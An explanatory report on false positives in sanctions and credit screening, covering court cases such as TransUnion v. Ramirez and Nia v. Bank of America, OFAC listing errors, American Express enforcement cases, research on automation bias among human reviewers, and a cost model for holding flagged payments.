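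When Ramirez called TransUnion, employees told him repeatedly that his report contained no alert. The company then mailed him a copy of the report that omitted the alert. The next day, it sent a separate letter that described him as a potential match but did not explain how to dispute this. Ramirez canceled a family vacation abroad because he feared what the match might lead to. TransUnion removed the alert after he wrote to the company on a lawyer's advice.

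Ramirez sued on behalf of the 8,185 people, including himself, who had requested their own credit reports and received a similar letter between January and July 2011. The class left out people whom TransUnion had flagged but who had not requested a report, so the total number wrongly flagged was probably much higher.

During the same months, TransUnion sent potential lenders the reports of 1,853 class members but not those of the other 6,332. A jury found that the company had willfully broken the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires credit agencies to follow reasonable procedures for accuracy. The jury awarded each class member about $7,300, or more than $60 million in total. The Ninth Circuit upheld the verdict but reduced the total to about $40 million.

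In June 2021, the US Supreme Court ruled by 5 votes to 4 that most of the class could not sue. As Howe explains in *Court limits standing in credit-reporting lawsuit*, the majority held that people can sue in federal court over a broken law only if they suffered a concrete injury. The 1,853 people whose reports had gone to businesses met that test. The other 6,332 did not, because TransUnion had not shown their false alerts to anyone else during the period. Only Ramirez could sue over the confusing letters, because the others had not proved that they opened theirs.

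The Court assumed that TransUnion had been careless and decided only who had suffered an injury, so its ruling did not approve matching by name alone. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for the four dissenters, argued that Congress had given each consumer a right to careful treatment, and that violating this right was enough to let the consumer sue.

The UC Berkeley Center for Consumer Law and Economic Justice (2021) and two other organizations had objected to the cutoff in a brief supporting Ramirez. TransUnion's records of who had seen the reports covered only the seven months in question. Over a longer period, from February 2010 to December 2013, the company had probably sent out each class member's report at least twice. If so, many of the 6,332 suffered the same kind of harm as the others but could not prove it from those records.

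The ruling matters for screening because many false positives stay inside a company. If a bank flags a customer, clears the alert and tells no one, the customer has probably suffered little. But a wrong label left in the file can cause harm later, when someone acts on it. Under the ruling, the customer may have to wait for that harm before a federal court will hear a claim for damages.

### Alessandro Bazzoni and errors in the list

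Matching software cannot correct a list that contains the wrong party. On January 19, 2021, OFAC sanctioned a network it accused of helping Venezuela evade restrictions on its oil sales. One target was Alessandro Bazzoni, an Italian-born resident of Lugano, Switzerland. OFAC also listed several companies it believed were his.

Some of the listed companies belonged to two other men named Alessandro Bazzoni. One ran a restaurant and pizzeria in Verona, and his company, AMG S.A.S. di Alessandro Bazzoni & C., was on the list, as Psaledakis and Cohen (2021) reported in *Cooking oil or crude?* The other was a graphic designer in Sardinia who made promotional material for local restaurants and gyms, according to The Maritime Executive's *Aiming at Venezuela, U.S. Accidentally Sanctions Small Business Owners*.

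The restaurant owner learned that his bank had blocked his account when he made a routine visit there on February 1. Williams (2022) quotes him as saying that he thought the news was a joke. A bank that checked his company against the SDN List would have found an exact match, and any further details in the entry would have confirmed it. A higher threshold or a more careful analyst would not have helped, because the mistake was made before the screening.

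Williams also describes the procedure that should have prevented the error. OFAC's investigators gather evidence from government agencies, foreign governments and public sources, and write it up in a memorandum. Officials from the Treasury, Justice and State Departments and other agencies then review the proposed listing as needed. Here the procedure failed to reveal that some of the companies belonged to different people with the same name.

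The restaurant owner sent the US government personal information to show who he was. Seventy-one days after the listing, on March 31, OFAC removed both men's businesses from the list, and the US Treasury acknowledged the mistake. The Bazzoni in Lugano remained listed.

TradeWinds, a shipping news service, reported that the restaurant owner's accounts reopened soon after the removal, but that the designer's did not. OFAC had corrected its mistake by delisting the designer's company, which ended the legal restriction but did not oblige any bank to take him back as a customer.

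It is unclear how often this happens. In the BBC's *Italian restaurant owner wrongly targeted by US sanctions*, sanctions lawyer Nicholas Turner said that the targets of such investigations are "often" completely innocent and may need months to resolve the matter. He added that the government sometimes relies on online information it has not properly verified. But lawyers in this field mostly see the cases that went wrong, so his impression is weak evidence of the share of listings that contain errors.

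### Keywords and crypto wallets

Some false positives occur even though nobody involved shares a name with a listed party. Banks also search payment messages for words connected with sanctioned countries and groups, and these words can appear in harmless payments. In 2016, JPMorgan Chase held a San Francisco man's payment to his dog walker because the memo line contained his dog's name, "Dash," which resembles "Daesh," another name for the Islamic State. The bank released the payment after a review.

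Place names also cause false alerts. A program that searches for "Cuba" would flag a rent payment for an apartment on Cuba Street in Wellington, New Zealand. An analyst could clear that alert in seconds, but if an automated system rejected the payment at once, the rent would arrive late.

In cryptocurrency, a person can be flagged because of money that someone else sent. In August 2022, OFAC sanctioned Tornado Cash, a service that mixed many users' cryptocurrency together, which made its source hard to trace. Soon afterward, an unknown person used it to send small amounts to the publicly known wallets of celebrities and business figures. Wallet owners generally can't refuse incoming transfers, so these people held funds from a sanctioned source without having done anything.

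Aave, a cryptocurrency lending service, used data from the analytics company TRM Labs to keep out risky wallets. Its website blocked some of the people who had received the transfers, including the entrepreneur Justin Sun, and Aave then had to correct the problem. The software correctly traced the money through Tornado Cash but wrongly treated receiving it as evidence about the recipient.

In September 2022, OFAC said that its rules technically applied to these transfers, but that it would not prioritize enforcement against recipients who reported them late, as long as the transfers had no other connection to sanctions. That reduced the legal risk for recipients but gave private services no guidance on how to treat the recipients' wallets. The US Treasury removed Tornado Cash from the list in March 2025.

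### Who is hit most

A person's chance of a false match depends on how many others have similar names and how many of them are on a list. Both vary between groups. The UC Berkeley center and its partners argued in their Ramirez brief that matching by name alone harms people of color most, especially Hispanic and Arab Americans.

The brief's evidence for Hispanic Americans came from the 2010 census, in which 26 surnames covered a quarter of the Hispanic population. On average, each of those surnames belonged to nearly 1 in 100 Hispanic Americans. If OFAC lists someone with one of them, a very large number of innocent people already share half of the name. A surname that only one person in 100,000 has would put far fewer people at risk of a false match. The brief also described the SDN List as dominated by Hispanic surnames, with nearly a quarter of the people on it coming from Mexico, Venezuela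 or Colombia.

This is a strong reason to expect a disparity, but the organizations did not count false alerts in each group. Their evidence for Arab Americans was less direct, because the census does not record Arab ethnicity. They pointed out that health researchers use names to identify people of Arab ancestry, which suggests that certain names are common in that population.

The groups most at risk also change as governments add and remove names. Four years after the brief, Allen and Hatfield named the most common source languages for names on OFAC's lists, and Spanish was not among them, although the two descriptions may rest on different ways of counting. Still, a person with a common Russian name is more likely to be falsely matched when the lists contain thousands of Russians than when they contain a few hundred.

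Huyut measured how misses, but not false positives, differed between types of names. The test used invented customers based on people on the UK and EU sanctions lists, with 200 customers for each type of name. A standard approximate matching program found every listed person whose name appeared exactly as on the list, 90.5% of those with Turkish spellings of Cyrillic names, and 69% of those with Turkish spellings of Arabic-origin names, such as "Abdurrahman" for "Abd al-Rahman."

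Screening could therefore produce both more false positives and more misses in the same community. An innocent man with a common name triggers an alert if his name is spelled as it is on the list, while a listed man may not trigger one if he uses a Turkish spelling.

Migrants who send money home may face a higher risk of false alerts because their payments are checked more often. At the time of the European Commission's 2022 assessment, payment firms screened every cross-border instant payment individually, but in some countries they regularly checked their customer lists instead of screening each domestic one. A worker in one of those countries who sent money abroad every month had twelve chances a year to trigger an alert that a neighbor paying local bills did not. This difference follows from how the firms screened, but the Commission did not compare false positive rates for migrants and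 other customers.

A false alert may also do more damage to a migrant. The Berkeley brief argued that an apparent link to terrorism or drug trafficking can be especially distressing for someone applying for permanent residence. That argument would hold even if migrants were flagged no more often than anyone else.

In 2017 the Charity & Security Network, which represents nonprofits, published a survey in which about two-thirds of US nonprofits working abroad reported difficulties with financial services, including delayed wire transfers. Aid groups often work in the countries that sanctions target, so their payments are likely to contain names of places and people that software flags. But the survey covered every kind of banking problem, so although it shows that delays were common, it does not show how many resulted from false matches. It also did not compare nonprofits with businesses that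 send money to the same places.

A bank could measure these disparities by running its software on innocent customers, or realistic invented ones, from each group and comparing the false positive rates. It would also need to record how long each stop lasted, because a group whose payments are often delayed two minutes may be better off than one whose members are rarely flagged but sometimes lose their accounts.

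## What human reviewers do with the alerts

The person who reviews a false alert largely determines how long it holds up the customer. Software may flag payments that have nothing to do with a sanctions target, and OFAC advised firms in 2015 that "human intervention becomes critical" at this point. Banks often divide the review between two levels. A level-1 analyst compares the customer with the list entry and either clears the alert or escalates it to a level-2 investigator.

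### What the analyst sees and decides

The *Wolfsberg Guidance on Sanctions Screening* (Wolfsberg Group, 2019) calls for a screening program that shows the reviewer all the relevant data from both the bank's records and the sanctions list. The reviewer should be able to decide from that data and record the reasons.

The 291-word policy in Huyut's test allows a reviewer to clear an alert only on clear evidence that the customer is not the listed person. Either the customer's birth date must conflict with every date in the list entry, or the name must differ from every listed name and alias. A swapped day and month or a year that is off by one does not count as a conflict. A variant spelling, a changed word order or a missing middle name does not make a name different. A different nationality is not enough by itself to clear an alert. The reviewer escalates all other alerts.

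Under this policy, an analyst could have cleared Sergio Ramirez, the car buyer in the TransUnion case, on his birth date alone. But if a customer shares a listed man's name and was born on April 3, 1970, while the list gives March 4, 1970, the analyst has to escalate the alert, because a clerk may have swapped the day and the month.

The analyst needs evidence to clear an alert but not to escalate it. If the list entry contains a similar name and no birth date, the analyst has no way to clear the customer under the policy. Sparse list entries therefore cause false alerts and also prolong them.

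Comparing birth dates also fails to clear some innocent people, and only a judgment about the name can clear them. Huyut applied the policy's date test mechanically to invented customers, and the test escalated 298 of the 1,653 innocent customers who had triggered an alert. Some had the same birth date as a listed person but a different surname.

Until September 2026, the US sanctions office, OFAC, told firms in its published steps that a match on only one part of a name, such as the surname, was not valid unless they had other reasons to suspect a violation. Whether only part of the name matches is now one of several questions for firms to weigh. For a well-known target, such as a government leader, OFAC suggests comparing photographs and news reports with the customer's identity documents.

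In a bank with two levels of review, level 2 reviewers do most of the remaining work on a doubtful alert, such as obtaining missing documents and checking for a license.

OFAC tells firms to keep "complete, accurate records" of the steps they took and the information they relied on, and it may ask to see the records. Because firms don't report cleared alerts, these records may be the only evidence of why an analyst let a payment through.

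Two levels of review protect better against escalating an innocent customer than against clearing a listed person, because a case normally reaches the investigator only if the level-1 analyst escalates it. Some banks therefore use what the Wolfsberg Group calls four-eye review, in which at least two people must approve a decision.

### Lists of people already cleared

Some firms keep lists of harmless customers to suppress repeat alerts. OFAC calls these false hit lists, while the Wolfsberg Group refers to "Good Guys" lists and whitelisting. A payment from a customer on such a list typically goes through without a hold or human review.

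The false hit list helps innocent customers, but it also extends the effect of a wrong decision. An analyst who mistakenly clears a listed person lets one payment through. If the analyst also adds that person to the false hit list, later payments may go through without human review.

OFAC's *False Hit Lists Guidance*, issued in October 2015, describes the use of these lists as "common and legitimate" but suggests that sanctions specialists help write the rules for a firm's list and check it periodically. If OFAC adds or changes an SDN entry that resembles a name on the false hit list, the software should not automatically suppress the resulting alert. Firms should also amend the list when sanctions programs change, for instance when OFAC revokes a general license. A meaningful change in a direct customer's details, such as a new address or owner, should prompt another review of that customer's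 entry.

The guidance matters most when a firm's software suppresses every alert about a customer instead of only the matches an analyst has rejected. Suppose a bank clears a customer named Khalid Mehmood because his identity number differs from those of the two listed men with that name. If Pakistan later lists a third Khalid Mehmood, he could be the customer. The bank will get an alert for the new entry if its software suppresses only the two rejected matches, but not if it suppresses every alert about the customer.

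### The 2015 American Express case

On March 26, 2015, Gerhard Wisser applied for an American Express prepaid travel card at a bank outside the United States that issued the cards. OFAC had put him on the SDN List six years earlier under sanctions against the spread of weapons of mass destruction.

The company's screening program, which it called a risk engine, identified him as a potential match, according to an enforcement release from OFAC (2020). It returned several messages declining the application, but the bank kept trying. The repeated attempts eventually made the program time out, which triggered an automatic approval.

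The program separately sent the application to a queue for manual review, where an analyst could still stop the card. The analyst wrongly concluded that the applicant was not the listed man and put him on the company's "Accept List" the same day.

Wisser loaded about $17,655 onto the card in two deposits on March 26. By May 19 he had withdrawn all but about $64 of it from ATMs in Germany and the United Arab Emirates. OFAC put the total at 41 transactions worth $35,246.82, which counts most of the money twice, as a deposit and as a withdrawal. American Express disclosed the violations itself, and OFAC issued a formal finding without a fine.

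OFAC called the automatic approval after a time-out "a critical shortcoming" of the company's compliance program. Engineers would say the system failed open, meaning a fault let the application through. A system that fails closed stops the transaction until someone has checked it. Huyut's test took that approach by sending an alert to level 2 if a language model's answer was unreadable.

Failing closed prevents misses, but it can harm innocent customers, as the rejected instant payments in the EU showed. Delaying a new travel card by a day usually does little harm, but delaying a rent payment may do more, especially if nobody is working through the queue of stopped cases.

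### The 2018 American Express case

In 2012, Walter Alexander Del Nogal Marquez obtained an additional American Express card on another person's account. OFAC added him to the SDN List on May 7, 2018, in connection with drug trafficking and money laundering. A few days later, American Express's software raised a "high confidence" alert.

In another enforcement release, OFAC (2022) describes an alert that matched on a man's name, birth date and Venezuelan national identity number. An analyst closed the alert without the second-level review that the company's procedures required for every high-confidence alert.

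The company found the connection about seven weeks later, on June 26, while an analyst was investigating a separate alert about news coverage for its money-laundering checks. As at Bank of Scotland, a check with a different main purpose exposed the missed match.

The next day, managers ordered staff to suspend all cards on the account. The employee who entered the suspension did not note that it concerned sanctions. When the account holder called on June 28 to ask what was wrong, a customer service employee lifted the suspension. The anti-money-laundering team noticed on June 29 and ordered a new one, but staff entered the wrong code. Seven more transactions went through between the June 28 call and July 6, when the company closed the account.

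Between the listing and the closure, the account processed 214 transactions worth $155,189.42. American Express paid $430,500 to settle the case.

The company already required second-level review before the 2018 events, but an analyst had been able to close the alert without it. Afterward, the company introduced automated controls to enforce the review and to notify senior compliance staff when someone closed a high-confidence alert without it. It also created a dedicated suspension code that no one could remove without the sanctions team's approval.

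### Trusting the software too much or too little

Automation bias means following a machine's output, or overlooking what it did not flag, despite contrary evidence. A reviewer with this bias might keep an innocent customer's account frozen because the match score is high, even though the birth dates differ.

Reviewers can also become too quick to dismiss alerts. People tend to take warnings less seriously after many false ones, which is called the cry-wolf effect. Psychologists have described a related low-prevalence effect, in which people searching for something rare miss it more often than they would if it were common. In hospitals, a similar problem is known as alert fatigue.

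Conditions in sanctions screening strongly favor this. In the earlier example, only 9 of 5,009 alerts were correct. An analyst who closed every alert unread would be right 99.8% of the time but would miss every listed person the software had found. A bank that judged its analysts by overall accuracy or speed would rate that analyst highly.

In both American Express cases, an analyst overruled software that had flagged the right man, so neither decision looks like deference to a machine. The 2018 case fits the cry-wolf explanation better, because the analyst dismissed an unusually strong match. But OFAC attributed the violations to human error and weaknesses in the compliance program. It did not report how many alerts the analyst handled or how many earlier high-confidence alerts had been false, and poor training could have produced the same mistake.

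Deference may have played some part in 2015. The match could have looked less serious if the analyst knew that the application already had an approval, but OFAC does not describe what the analyst saw. The employee who lifted the suspension in 2018 had a simpler problem, because the code had no comment showing that it concerned sanctions.

Both accounts come from enforcement releases, which OFAC publishes when firms process prohibited transactions. A reviewer who trusted a false alert and kept an innocent person's money frozen would not normally appear in one, so these cases cannot show which failure is more common.

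The car salesman in the TransUnion case is a clearer example of deference because he relied on the alert even though the birth dates in the credit report did not match. A bank analyst could make the same mistake with a third Khalid Mehmood by trusting a score of 0.98 over a different identity number.

An innocent customer can also remain stuck when the reviewer is unbiased, if the list entry contains too little information to rule out a match.

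### Experiments on people who check automated advice

In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues asked 2,784 online workers in the United States to check greenhouse gas figures. Each worker saw ten tables from company reports, each with a number that an AI had supposedly extracted from it, and marked the number as right or wrong. The researchers had chosen the numbers themselves to control the errors.

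The researchers randomly varied three conditions. Some participants had to supply the correct number whenever they rejected a suggested one. Some saw three correct suggestions at the start, while others saw three wrong ones. Half were told that the most accurate 10% would earn a £0.75 bonus. The researchers then measured performance on the other seven tables, four of which came with wrong suggestions.

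Participants who had to supply a correction rejected fewer suggestions, both wrong and right. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%, but accuracy no longer differed once the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics. Neither the early errors nor the bonus had a meaningful effect.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) cites this experiment as evidence of automation bias. It reports that people corrected fewer errors when correction took more effort, but doesn't mention that overall accuracy held up. It also reports that participants with a favorable view of AI corrected fewer errors. That result is a correlation among participants who had completed an earlier survey, fewer than half of the total.

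Extra work discourages people from choosing an answer, so the form analysts use to record a decision can influence that decision. If an analyst can clear an alert with one click but has to write a page to escalate it, the bank may get too few escalations. If clearing requires the long explanation instead, more innocent customers may have to wait.

Detection also depended on the kind of error. Participants caught 82% of misspelled or invented numbers and about 77% of numbers from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that took an understanding of the reporting rules to spot. If analysts are similar, they may notice a wrong digit in a passport number more reliably than they recognize an unfamiliar transliteration.

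The experiment is a weak guide to how often analysts defer to software. Every participant saw suggestions, so there was no unaided group for comparison. More than half of the suggestions on the scored tables were wrong, whereas almost all sanctions alerts are wrong. The participants also had no professional experience.

Experience may make a large difference to automation bias. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, found nine studies that reported automation bias and four that did not. Most of the nine used online workers or gave participants tasks unlike their jobs. Studies of experts doing realistic tasks found much weaker bias, and they included all four that found none. Ziadeh and Knoche suspect that many participants in the other studies had little reason to check the advice carefully.

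That explanation is plausible, but the studies also differed in difficulty and design, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of expertise. The bonus Beck and colleagues offered did not improve accuracy either, though it was small and most participants could not win it.

Experts sometimes give up a correct answer when an AI gives them a wrong one. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumor cells in 20 images. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task two weeks later with AI estimates. They performed better overall with the AI, but the researchers found a 7% rate of automation bias, which they defined as wrong advice overturning a correct first judgment. More experienced participants relied less on the AI.

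Evidence on people who work for the state also suggests that they do not simply defer to advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets training to become army officers at the US Military Academy with members of the public. Participants made an identification, received advice that sometimes contradicted it, and could change their answer. They switched to a wrong answer at a rate of 9.0% in one group and 3.9% in the other. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice.

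The study tested only whether people followed wrong advice, not whether they overlooked problems that the system failed to flag. Cadets in an experiment also differ from civil servants or bank analysts who handle similar cases every day.

### How repeated exposure changes behavior

An analyst may review thousands of alerts, so a short experiment can miss the most important effects. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomized trials of people using algorithms and found that only 51 (18.6%) accounted for changes in behavior over repeated use.

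Wang and Baiocchi separate the immediate effect of receiving help for the first time from the habituation effect of having received it before. The total effect is the sum of the two:

Total effect = immediate effect + habituation effect

For example, in a one-day trial, reviewers might catch 5 more listed parties out of every 100 with a new match score than without it. If months of use then made them less attentive, so that they caught 8 fewer than first-time users of the score would, they would catch 3 fewer than they did without the score, and the trial would not have shown this loss.

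Wang and Baiocchi propose measuring these effects by randomly assigning some people to use the algorithm throughout a trial and others to work without it. Further groups would start or stop using it at different times. Comparing new users with long-term users would show habituation, and the groups that stop would show whether people had lost skill while relying on the tool. A bank could test match scores this way, but it would need test cases with known answers because correct sanctions matches are too rare to give a reliable result quickly.

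### The missing test of bank analysts

No published experiment appears to have measured automation bias or the cry-wolf effect among people who review sanctions or money-laundering alerts. Huyut compared language models with fixed rules, not with human analysts.

*Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a month-long field trial of software that looks for accounts used to move criminal money. Three full-time analysts received alerts with explanations written by a language model. The share of useful alerts rose from 61% under the previous system to more than 89%, and the analysts reported that the explanations made their work less mentally demanding.

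Less effort could mean that the analysts found the relevant facts faster, or that they questioned the software less. Their feedback cannot show which. To find out, the bank would have to include some persuasive but wrong explanations and see how often the analysts accepted them.

*Machine Learning in Transaction Monitoring* (2022) describes a bank whose program scores certain money-laundering alerts from 1 to 100 and automatically closes the lowest-scoring ones. A dedicated team evaluates the closed alerts, which the usual investigators never see. The team can find alerts that the software closed by mistake, but its reviews do not measure how the score affects the investigators who handle the rest.

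Anyone designing a sanctions review system therefore has to rely on evidence from medicine, online work and military training. None of that evidence comes from a setting that combines trained analysts, very rare true matches and a legal penalty for missing one.

### Which remedies could help

*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) describes the causes of and remedies for automation bias as scientifically uncertain. A remedy for excessive trust may not help reviewers who dismiss too many alerts, and may lead them to dismiss even more.

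Asking reviewers to decide before they see the software's advice is one way to reduce deference. According to Ziadeh and Knoche, people rely more on a recommendation if they see it before forming their own view. Several studies in their survey found that people made better decisions when they formed a view first and then used the AI to check it.

Banks can apply this only in part, because the analyst already knows that the software has flagged the customer. But they could hide the match score until the analyst has compared the birth dates and identity numbers. This might protect an innocent person with a high score. It probably would not have helped in the 2018 American Express case, where the "high confidence" label was correct and the analyst should have heeded it.

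Test alerts address careless dismissal more directly. Bengio and colleagues mention "reliance drills," which organizations can use to check whether employees depend too heavily on AI. A bank could similarly invent sanctioned customers, add them to its alert queue, and count how many its analysts clear.

Real matches are too rare to show how often analysts miss them. If analysts correctly escalate all 9 listed parties in a queue, their true miss rate could still be as high as 28%, at 95% confidence. If they also catch all of 100 realistic test alerts, the upper limit for such alerts falls to about 3%. Test alerts would also make matches less rare, which might keep analysts more attentive, though nobody appears to have tested this in sanctions review.

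The test cases should include innocent customers whom the evidence clearly rules out as matches. If a bank tests only for missed matches, analysts can get a perfect score by escalating everyone. Testing both kinds of case would show whether analysts missed fewer matches because they judged better or because they made more innocent people wait.

Workload limits matter because good procedures take time. At two minutes each, 5,009 alerts take about 167 hours, roughly a month of work for one full-time analyst. At ten minutes each, they take about 835 hours. A bank that wants more careful reviews has to hire more people, reduce the number of alerts or accept longer delays. Otherwise, its analysts may close alerts without investigating them properly, as staff at one Latvian institution did.

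The experimental evidence on time pressure is mixed. In Rosbach and colleagues' experiment, time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger and increased reliance on the AI. Beck and colleagues found almost no correlation between time spent and accuracy before adjusting for other factors, but after adjustment, slower participants were more accurate. Slower participants also rejected more correct suggestions. Because participants chose their own pace, the study does not show what would happen if a bank gave its analysts more time.

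Enforced second review has the clearest connection to a documented failure. If software had prevented the analyst from closing the 2018 alert alone, another person would have had a chance to notice the matching identity number. But the benefit depends on the second reviewer working independently. If two reviewers each miss 10% of listed parties and their errors are unrelated, together they miss 1%, but if the second approves whatever the first decided, they still miss 10%. Showing the second reviewer the evidence without the first reviewer's conclusion would make the check more independent.

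A second review of every cleared alert would nearly double the level-1 workload, and would mostly confirm that the first analyst was right. Limiting it to strong matches, as American Express's rule did, adds much less work. A bank could also recheck a random sample of the rest, including names that analysts have added to the false-hit list.

The company's locked suspension code addresses a different weakness by preventing employees who don't know why a card was suspended from lifting the suspension. The lock also applies when the match is wrong, so an innocent customer can no longer get the card restored by explaining the mistake to the person who answers the phone, and has to wait for the sanctions team's approval.

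## Who bears the cost of each kind of error

American Express had a financial reason to make a suspended card hard to restore. Civil liability under US sanctions law is strict, so OFAC can penalize even an unknowing violation. A bank that stops an innocent customer by mistake faces no matching penalty and may not owe the customer anything.

### What a miss costs

Carelessness has more effect on the size of a penalty than on whether OFAC can impose one. The 2018 American Express violations began with an analyst's mistake, and OFAC classed them as "non-egregious," but the company still paid to settle.

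| | Total | Average per transaction |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the 214 transactions | $155,189.42 | $725 |
| Statutory maximum penalty | $331,288,050 | $1,548,075 |
| Base penalty | $574,000 | $2,682 |
| Settlement | $430,500 | $2,012 |

The maximum penalty was more than 2,000 times the value of the transactions. OFAC's guidelines led to a much lower base penalty, which for a non-egregious case that the company has not voluntarily disclosed is the sum of a scheduled amount for each violation. OFAC then took 25% off, after weighing the company's cooperation and improved controls against its size, its sophistication and the benefit to an account linked to a man listed for drug trafficking.

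The settlement was 0.13% of the maximum penalty, so a bank that planned for the maximum would greatly overestimate what it was likely to pay. Regulators can't penalize misses they don't discover, and even a discovered miss may bring no fine, as in the 2015 American Express case. Bank of Scotland, however, paid about twice the value of the payments it had processed.

Besides penalties, American Express paid to retrain staff, move the screening work to a central team and add a flag that sends money-laundering cases with a possible sanctions link to its sanctions specialists.

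In Britain, a firm that reports its own screening failure can now save less than before. OFSI halved Bank of Scotland's penalty from £320,000 to £160,000 because the bank's parent company reported the breach. OFSI says that under new guidance, disclosure and cooperation together can earn a discount of up to 30%, which would have left the bank paying at least £224,000.

### Legal protection for mistaken stops

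The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the statute behind many US sanctions programs, protects firms that act on it. Under 50 U.S.C. 1702(a)(3), no court may hold a person liable for anything "done or omitted in good faith" in connection with administering the act, or in reliance on it or on regulations, instructions and directions issued under it.

The US Department of Justice applied this protection to frozen Iranian assets in an early opinion, concluding that a Federal Reserve Bank that obeyed the president's orders in good faith would not be liable to creditors who had obtained court orders against the money. That bank would have been following a direct command, but most screening decisions involve more discretion, because the law forbids dealings with listed parties and leaves the firm to work out who they are.

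In *Nia v. Bank of America, N.A.* (2026), the Ninth Circuit extended the protection to a discretionary policy. Mohammad Farshad Abdollah Nia, an Iranian citizen living in the United States, opened a credit card account with the bank in 2015. US regulations bar banks from serving people who ordinarily live in Iran, except while those people are outside Iran. The regulations did not require the bank to close the account of an Iranian who lived in the United States.

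The bank regularly asked citizens of comprehensively sanctioned countries for documents showing where they lived. Customers could use some documents repeatedly and others only once. Nia sent his driver's license until 2019, when the bank asked him for an update and mistakenly listed an immigration form, the I-797C, as reusable. He sent the form. In August the bank wrote to him that his proof would soon expire, and repeated the mistake.

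An employee told Nia by phone in September that she saw nothing concerning about his account. He sent the same form again, and the bank replied that it was insufficient. Nia assumed the letter was an error and ignored it. The bank restricted his account on October 1 and closed it on October 21.

Nia sued under federal and California laws on discrimination, credit and unfair competition. He argued that the good-faith clause covers only actions that the regulations compel. The court disagreed because "pursuant to" can mean "in accordance with" and the clause also covers instructions and directions. The court considered it sufficient that OFAC's guidelines allow banks to treat citizenship of a comprehensively sanctioned country as a risk factor.

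The court also did not think the mistaken letters showed bad faith. Nia pointed to seven complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, but the court thought seven was too few when the bank had served 67,000 Iranian citizens since 2016. The number of complaints is a poor guide to how many customers wrongly lost accounts, because many people never complain to a regulator, but the court was deciding only whether the bank had acted in good faith.

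The ruling binds federal trial courts in nine western states. It concerned proof of residence rather than a name match, but a bank that froze a stranger's money over a shared name could make much the same argument. Comparing names with the SDN List is at least as closely tied to sanctions law as asking Iranian citizens for documents. A customer might still win by showing that the bank acted in bad faith, for instance by keeping the money after receiving clear proof that he was someone else.

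The protection also has limits. The trial court let Nia pursue a claim that the bank had failed to give him a notice required by credit law, though he dropped it before appealing. Sergio Ramirez's lawsuit shows that a false positive can cost a company money, but it was brought under a statute specific to credit reporting.

The bank in Nia's case was protected even though it relied too heavily on citizenship data, but OFAC has penalized other banks for relying on it too little. The Ninth Circuit cited a 2021 settlement in which TD Bank paid $115,005.04 over apparent violations of the sanctions on North Korea and drug traffickers. A compliance manager who compared the two cases would have good reason to ask customers for more documents.

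### When it is cheaper to hold a payment

Suppose a bank cannot resolve an alert and has to either hold the payment or release it. Let *p* be the probability that the payment involves a listed party. *C*<sub>hold</sub> is the cost of holding an innocent person's payment, and *C*<sub>miss</sub> is the cost of releasing a listed party's payment. If correct decisions cost nothing, holding has an average cost of (1 − *p*) × *C*<sub>hold</sub>, and releasing has an average cost of *p* × *C*<sub>miss</sub>. Holding is cheaper when:

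(1 − *p*) × *C*<sub>hold</sub> < *p* × *C*<sub>miss</sub>

Adding *p* × *C*<sub>hold</sub> to both sides gives *C*<sub>hold</sub> < *p* × (*C*<sub>hold</sub> + *C*<sub>miss</sub>). The bank should therefore hold the payment when:

*p* > *C*<sub>hold</sub> / (*C*<sub>hold</sub> + *C*<sub>miss</sub>)

Suppose, using invented figures, that a wrong hold costs the bank $50 in staff time and lost business, while a miss costs it $400,000. The cut-off is then a 50 / 400,050 chance of a true match, which is 0.0125%, or about 1 in 8,000. Above that, the bank saves money on average by holding the payment.

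Now suppose the hold also costs the customer $5,000, perhaps because a house purchase falls through. If the bank counted that loss as its own, the cut-off would be 5,050 / 405,050, or about 1.25%. It would hold the payment only if the chance of a true match was better than about 1 in 80.

At the lower cut-off, the bank is willing to hold 8,000 innocent payments to stop one that involves a listed party. Those holds cost the bank $400,000, the same amount it saves by stopping that one payment, but they cost its customers $40 million. The bank's decision makes financial sense only because its customers bear 99% of the cost of the wrong holds.

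In the earlier example, 9 of 5,009 alerts were correct, so an unreviewed alert has about a 0.18% chance of being correct. If the bank counted only its own costs, it would hold every flagged payment, but if it also counted a $5,000 loss to each customer, it would release them all until it had better evidence.

### What the calculation leaves out

The bank's third option is to check. An analyst who spends two minutes comparing birth dates may find that the customer is clearly innocent or very likely the listed person. Checking is usually better than acting on the initial probability.

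The cost of a hold also depends on how long it lasts. Few customers lose $5,000 because a wire is two minutes late. If a short hold costs the customer $1, the cut-off rises only from 0.0125% to 0.0127%, so it is easy to justify holding a payment briefly while someone checks it. The case for releasing the payment grows stronger each day the bank holds it without finding new evidence.

Misses also become more expensive with time. The American Express account averaged 3.6 transactions a day between the listing and the closure, so each extra day added about $9,600 at the average base penalty per transaction. A bank risks less by releasing one payment to a new recipient than by leaving a whole account open.

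The $400,000 in the example applies only if every miss leads to a penalty. If the authorities discover and punish only one miss in ten, the average cost falls to $40,000 and the bank's cut-off rises to 0.125%. But a manager whose job depends on avoiding a scandal may give more weight to the worst case than to the average, and the worst case for the American Express violations was $331 million.

The bank rarely knows *p* precisely either, because a match score of 0.93 does not mean a 93% probability that two records refer to the same person. To turn scores into probabilities, a bank would need to know how often past alerts with similar scores were correct, but true matches are too rare for most banks to estimate this well.

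The law does not permit a bank to process a listed party's payment just because the bank thought a true match was unlikely. The formula describes only what a bank gains financially from holding or releasing a payment, but it helps explain why a law-abiding bank is cautious. A bank that has to accept some uncertainty will want most of its mistakes to be holds on legitimate payments.

### Closing accounts and refusing customers

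Over-compliance means refusing lawful business to reduce legal risk or expense. Closing Nia's account is an example, because he lived in the United States and the regulations did not bar the bank from serving him.

A bank may drop customers even if it is sure they are innocent. Suppose it earns $100 a year from a woman who sends money to her parents every month. Each transfer triggers an alert that costs $10 to clear, or $120 a year, so the bank loses $20 a year on her account. The bank could stop the alerts by adding her to a list of known false matches, but closing the account is simpler and eliminates any risk that she is the sanctioned person after all.

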